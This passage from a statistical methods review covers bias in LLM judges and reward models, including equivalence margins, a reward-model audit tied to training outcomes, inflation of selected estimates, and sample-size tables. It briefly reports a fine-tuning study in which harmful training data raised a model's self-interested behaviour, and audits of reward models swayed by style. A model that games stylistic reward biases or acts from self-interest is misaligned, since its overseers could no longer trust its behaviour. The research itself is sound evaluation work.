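Zero may not be the right neutral value for the correlation either. Lamparth and colleagues note that longer answers are over-represented among the answers people choose in preference datasets. The 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench pairs where people had a preference. If people favoured longer answers in those pairs too, a judge that closely matched their choices would have a positive correlation without any bias of its own.

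The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 independent pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02, so chance alone would typically produce values larger than most of these. The 21 correlations are not independent, because all the judges saw the same pairs, but the calculation is still worth checking. For example, each judge saw every pair in both orders. If the analysis recorded which position won but didn't reverse the length difference when the order was swapped, a real preference for length would cancel out.

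### What could justify a margin

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* recommends basing the margin on the intended use and fixing it before the test. Lukassen and colleagues call their margin of 0.05 a judgement call and also report results for two other margins. There are at least three ways to justify a margin more firmly.

**Human disagreement** is one basis for setting the margin, the largest difference treated as negligible. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaces one human annotator at a time with a language model and tests whether agreement among the annotators changes. Its margin is a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the natural variability among the human annotators. This ties the margin to differences that people already tolerate, but it also makes the test easier to pass when the annotators are careless. Unlike random disagreement, which tends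 to average out over many answers, a consistent bias persists, so it could decide a ranking even if it is smaller than the typical disagreement between two people.

**Changed rankings** give a margin for judges that compare models. Suppose a list raises an answer's chance of winning by δ, and one model uses lists in an additional share s of its answers compared with its rival. The bias then changes the model's win rate by about

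s × δ.

If its win rate would otherwise be 48% and s is 0.3, a δ of about 0.067 is enough to raise it to 50%. The margin should be smaller than that, and smaller still if the win rate would otherwise be closer to 50%.

The benchmark also affects how much a small shift matters. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by agreement (Cohen's kappa) with each benchmark's labels. Neighbouring judges were about 0.006 apart on average on MT-Bench and about 0.03 apart on JudgeBench, whose labels concern correctness. A shift of 0.01 in kappa could therefore easily change a judge's rank on MT-Bench but would usually matter less on JudgeBench.

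**Harm after training** would be the most relevant basis for a reward model's margin, but it is expensive to measure. Zang and colleagues tried to link their audit to training. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models from the 26 they had audited on the Chat subset. They used each one to train two language models from the same Llama3-8B starting point. They trained one on clean data, and for the other they altered the prompts and steered the model towards answers with the stylistic changes from the audit. GPT-5 then compared each pair's answers, with instructions to judge logic, accuracy and depth and to ignore style, format and language.

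The higher a reward model's risk in the audit, the less often the model from the altered run won (rank correlation −0.881). Comparing two language models trained with the same reward model is a strength of the design, because it partly separates sensitivity to the alterations from the reward model's general quality.

Choosing models from the extremes of risk makes the correlation stronger than it would be among typical reward models. If all five low-risk models did better than all five high-risk ones, but risk had no relation to performance within either group, the rank correlation would still average −0.76. The result is therefore good evidence that the groups differ, but weak evidence that the audit can rank similar reward models.

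The test also relied on a single judge, whose preferences may have influenced the results despite its instructions. Both the audit and the training used RM-Bench's Chat data and the same kinds of alteration, so the correlation may be weaker with other prompts. A rank correlation also can't provide a margin, because it doesn't show how large an effect must be to harm training.

Finding that point would take a series of reward models with planted biases of known sizes. In a fine-tuning study with a similar design, Kaplan varied the share of harmful medical advice in the training data from 0% to 100% and measured how a language model's behaviour changed on unrelated questions. When the model reasoned before answering, no clear change appeared until the share reached 90%. Without reasoning, the change grew steadily and reached 15 percentage points at 50%. The size at which a reward bias becomes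 harmful may depend just as strongly on how people use the trained model.

The threshold for correcting a bias should also reflect the downsides of the correction. Lamparth and colleagues warn that penalising length uniformly can remove useful information from answers, so it may be better to leave a small length bias alone.

### Why selected biases look larger than they are

Even when a bias is real, reporting only significant results tends to select estimates that sampling error has pushed upwards. Suppose the true d is 0.2 and the test is one-sided at the 5% level. With 100 pairs, the estimate must be at least 0.166 to be significant, and the significant estimates average about 0.26. If the true d is 0.1, they average about 0.23, more than twice the true value. With 400 pairs and a true d of 0.1, they average about 0.13.

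Requiring the estimate itself to exceed a margin makes the estimates that pass even more exaggerated. If the true d is 0.15, then among estimates based on 100 pairs each, those that meet Reward Auditor's rule with a margin of 0.20 average about 0.26. The estimated risks of the five high-risk reward models in the training test were probably somewhat exaggerated for the same reason.

One of Kaplan's estimates shrank in a new sample. From a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, he selected two that had changed clearly. One of them, self-interest, changed by about 18 percentage points, with an interval from about 7 to 30. He then wrote new questions and found a change of 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. The intervals overlap, so the drop could be ordinary sampling error, but some shrinkage is expected when behaviours are selected because they changed clearly.

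Selecting individual pairs can have the same effect. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for potential biases in a sample of 50 pairs and keeps an explanation only if the reward model disagreed with the human preference and a counterfactual test supported the explanation. This is a sensible way to find candidate biases, but estimating how large or common they are requires new pairs.

### Planning a sample for a chosen margin

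For a two-sided test against zero at the 5% level, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors. The number of prompts needed to support a claim about a margin depends mainly on the distance between the true effect and the margin. The table gives the approximate number of prompts needed for 80% power, with effects in standard deviations of the paired differences.

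| Claim | Assumed true effect | Margin | Independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias is not zero | 0.20 | none | 200 |
| The bias is larger than the margin | 0.30 | 0.20 | 790 |
| The bias is larger than the margin | 0.25 | 0.20 | 3,140 |
| The bias is negligible | 0 | 0.20 | 210 |
| The bias is negligible | 0 | 0.10 | 860 |
| The bias is negligible | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2,470 |

If a judge never calls ties, its verdicts have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a margin of five percentage points in the win rate is about 0.1 standard deviations. Showing that a truly indifferent judge stays within that margin takes about 860 prompts. If several prompts share a scenario, the researcher has to multiply this number by the design effect.

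When a study is too small to show equivalence within its margin, the researcher can still report the smallest margin that the data would support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for its null results. One estimate from 20 items was 0.06 standard deviations, and the 90% interval ruled out effects of about 0.26 or more in either direction. The paper doesn't treat this as a finding of equivalence, because the bound came from the data rather than from a decision about what matters. Another result had a bound of 0.427, which the paper calls inconclusive because a reasonable margin would be smaller.
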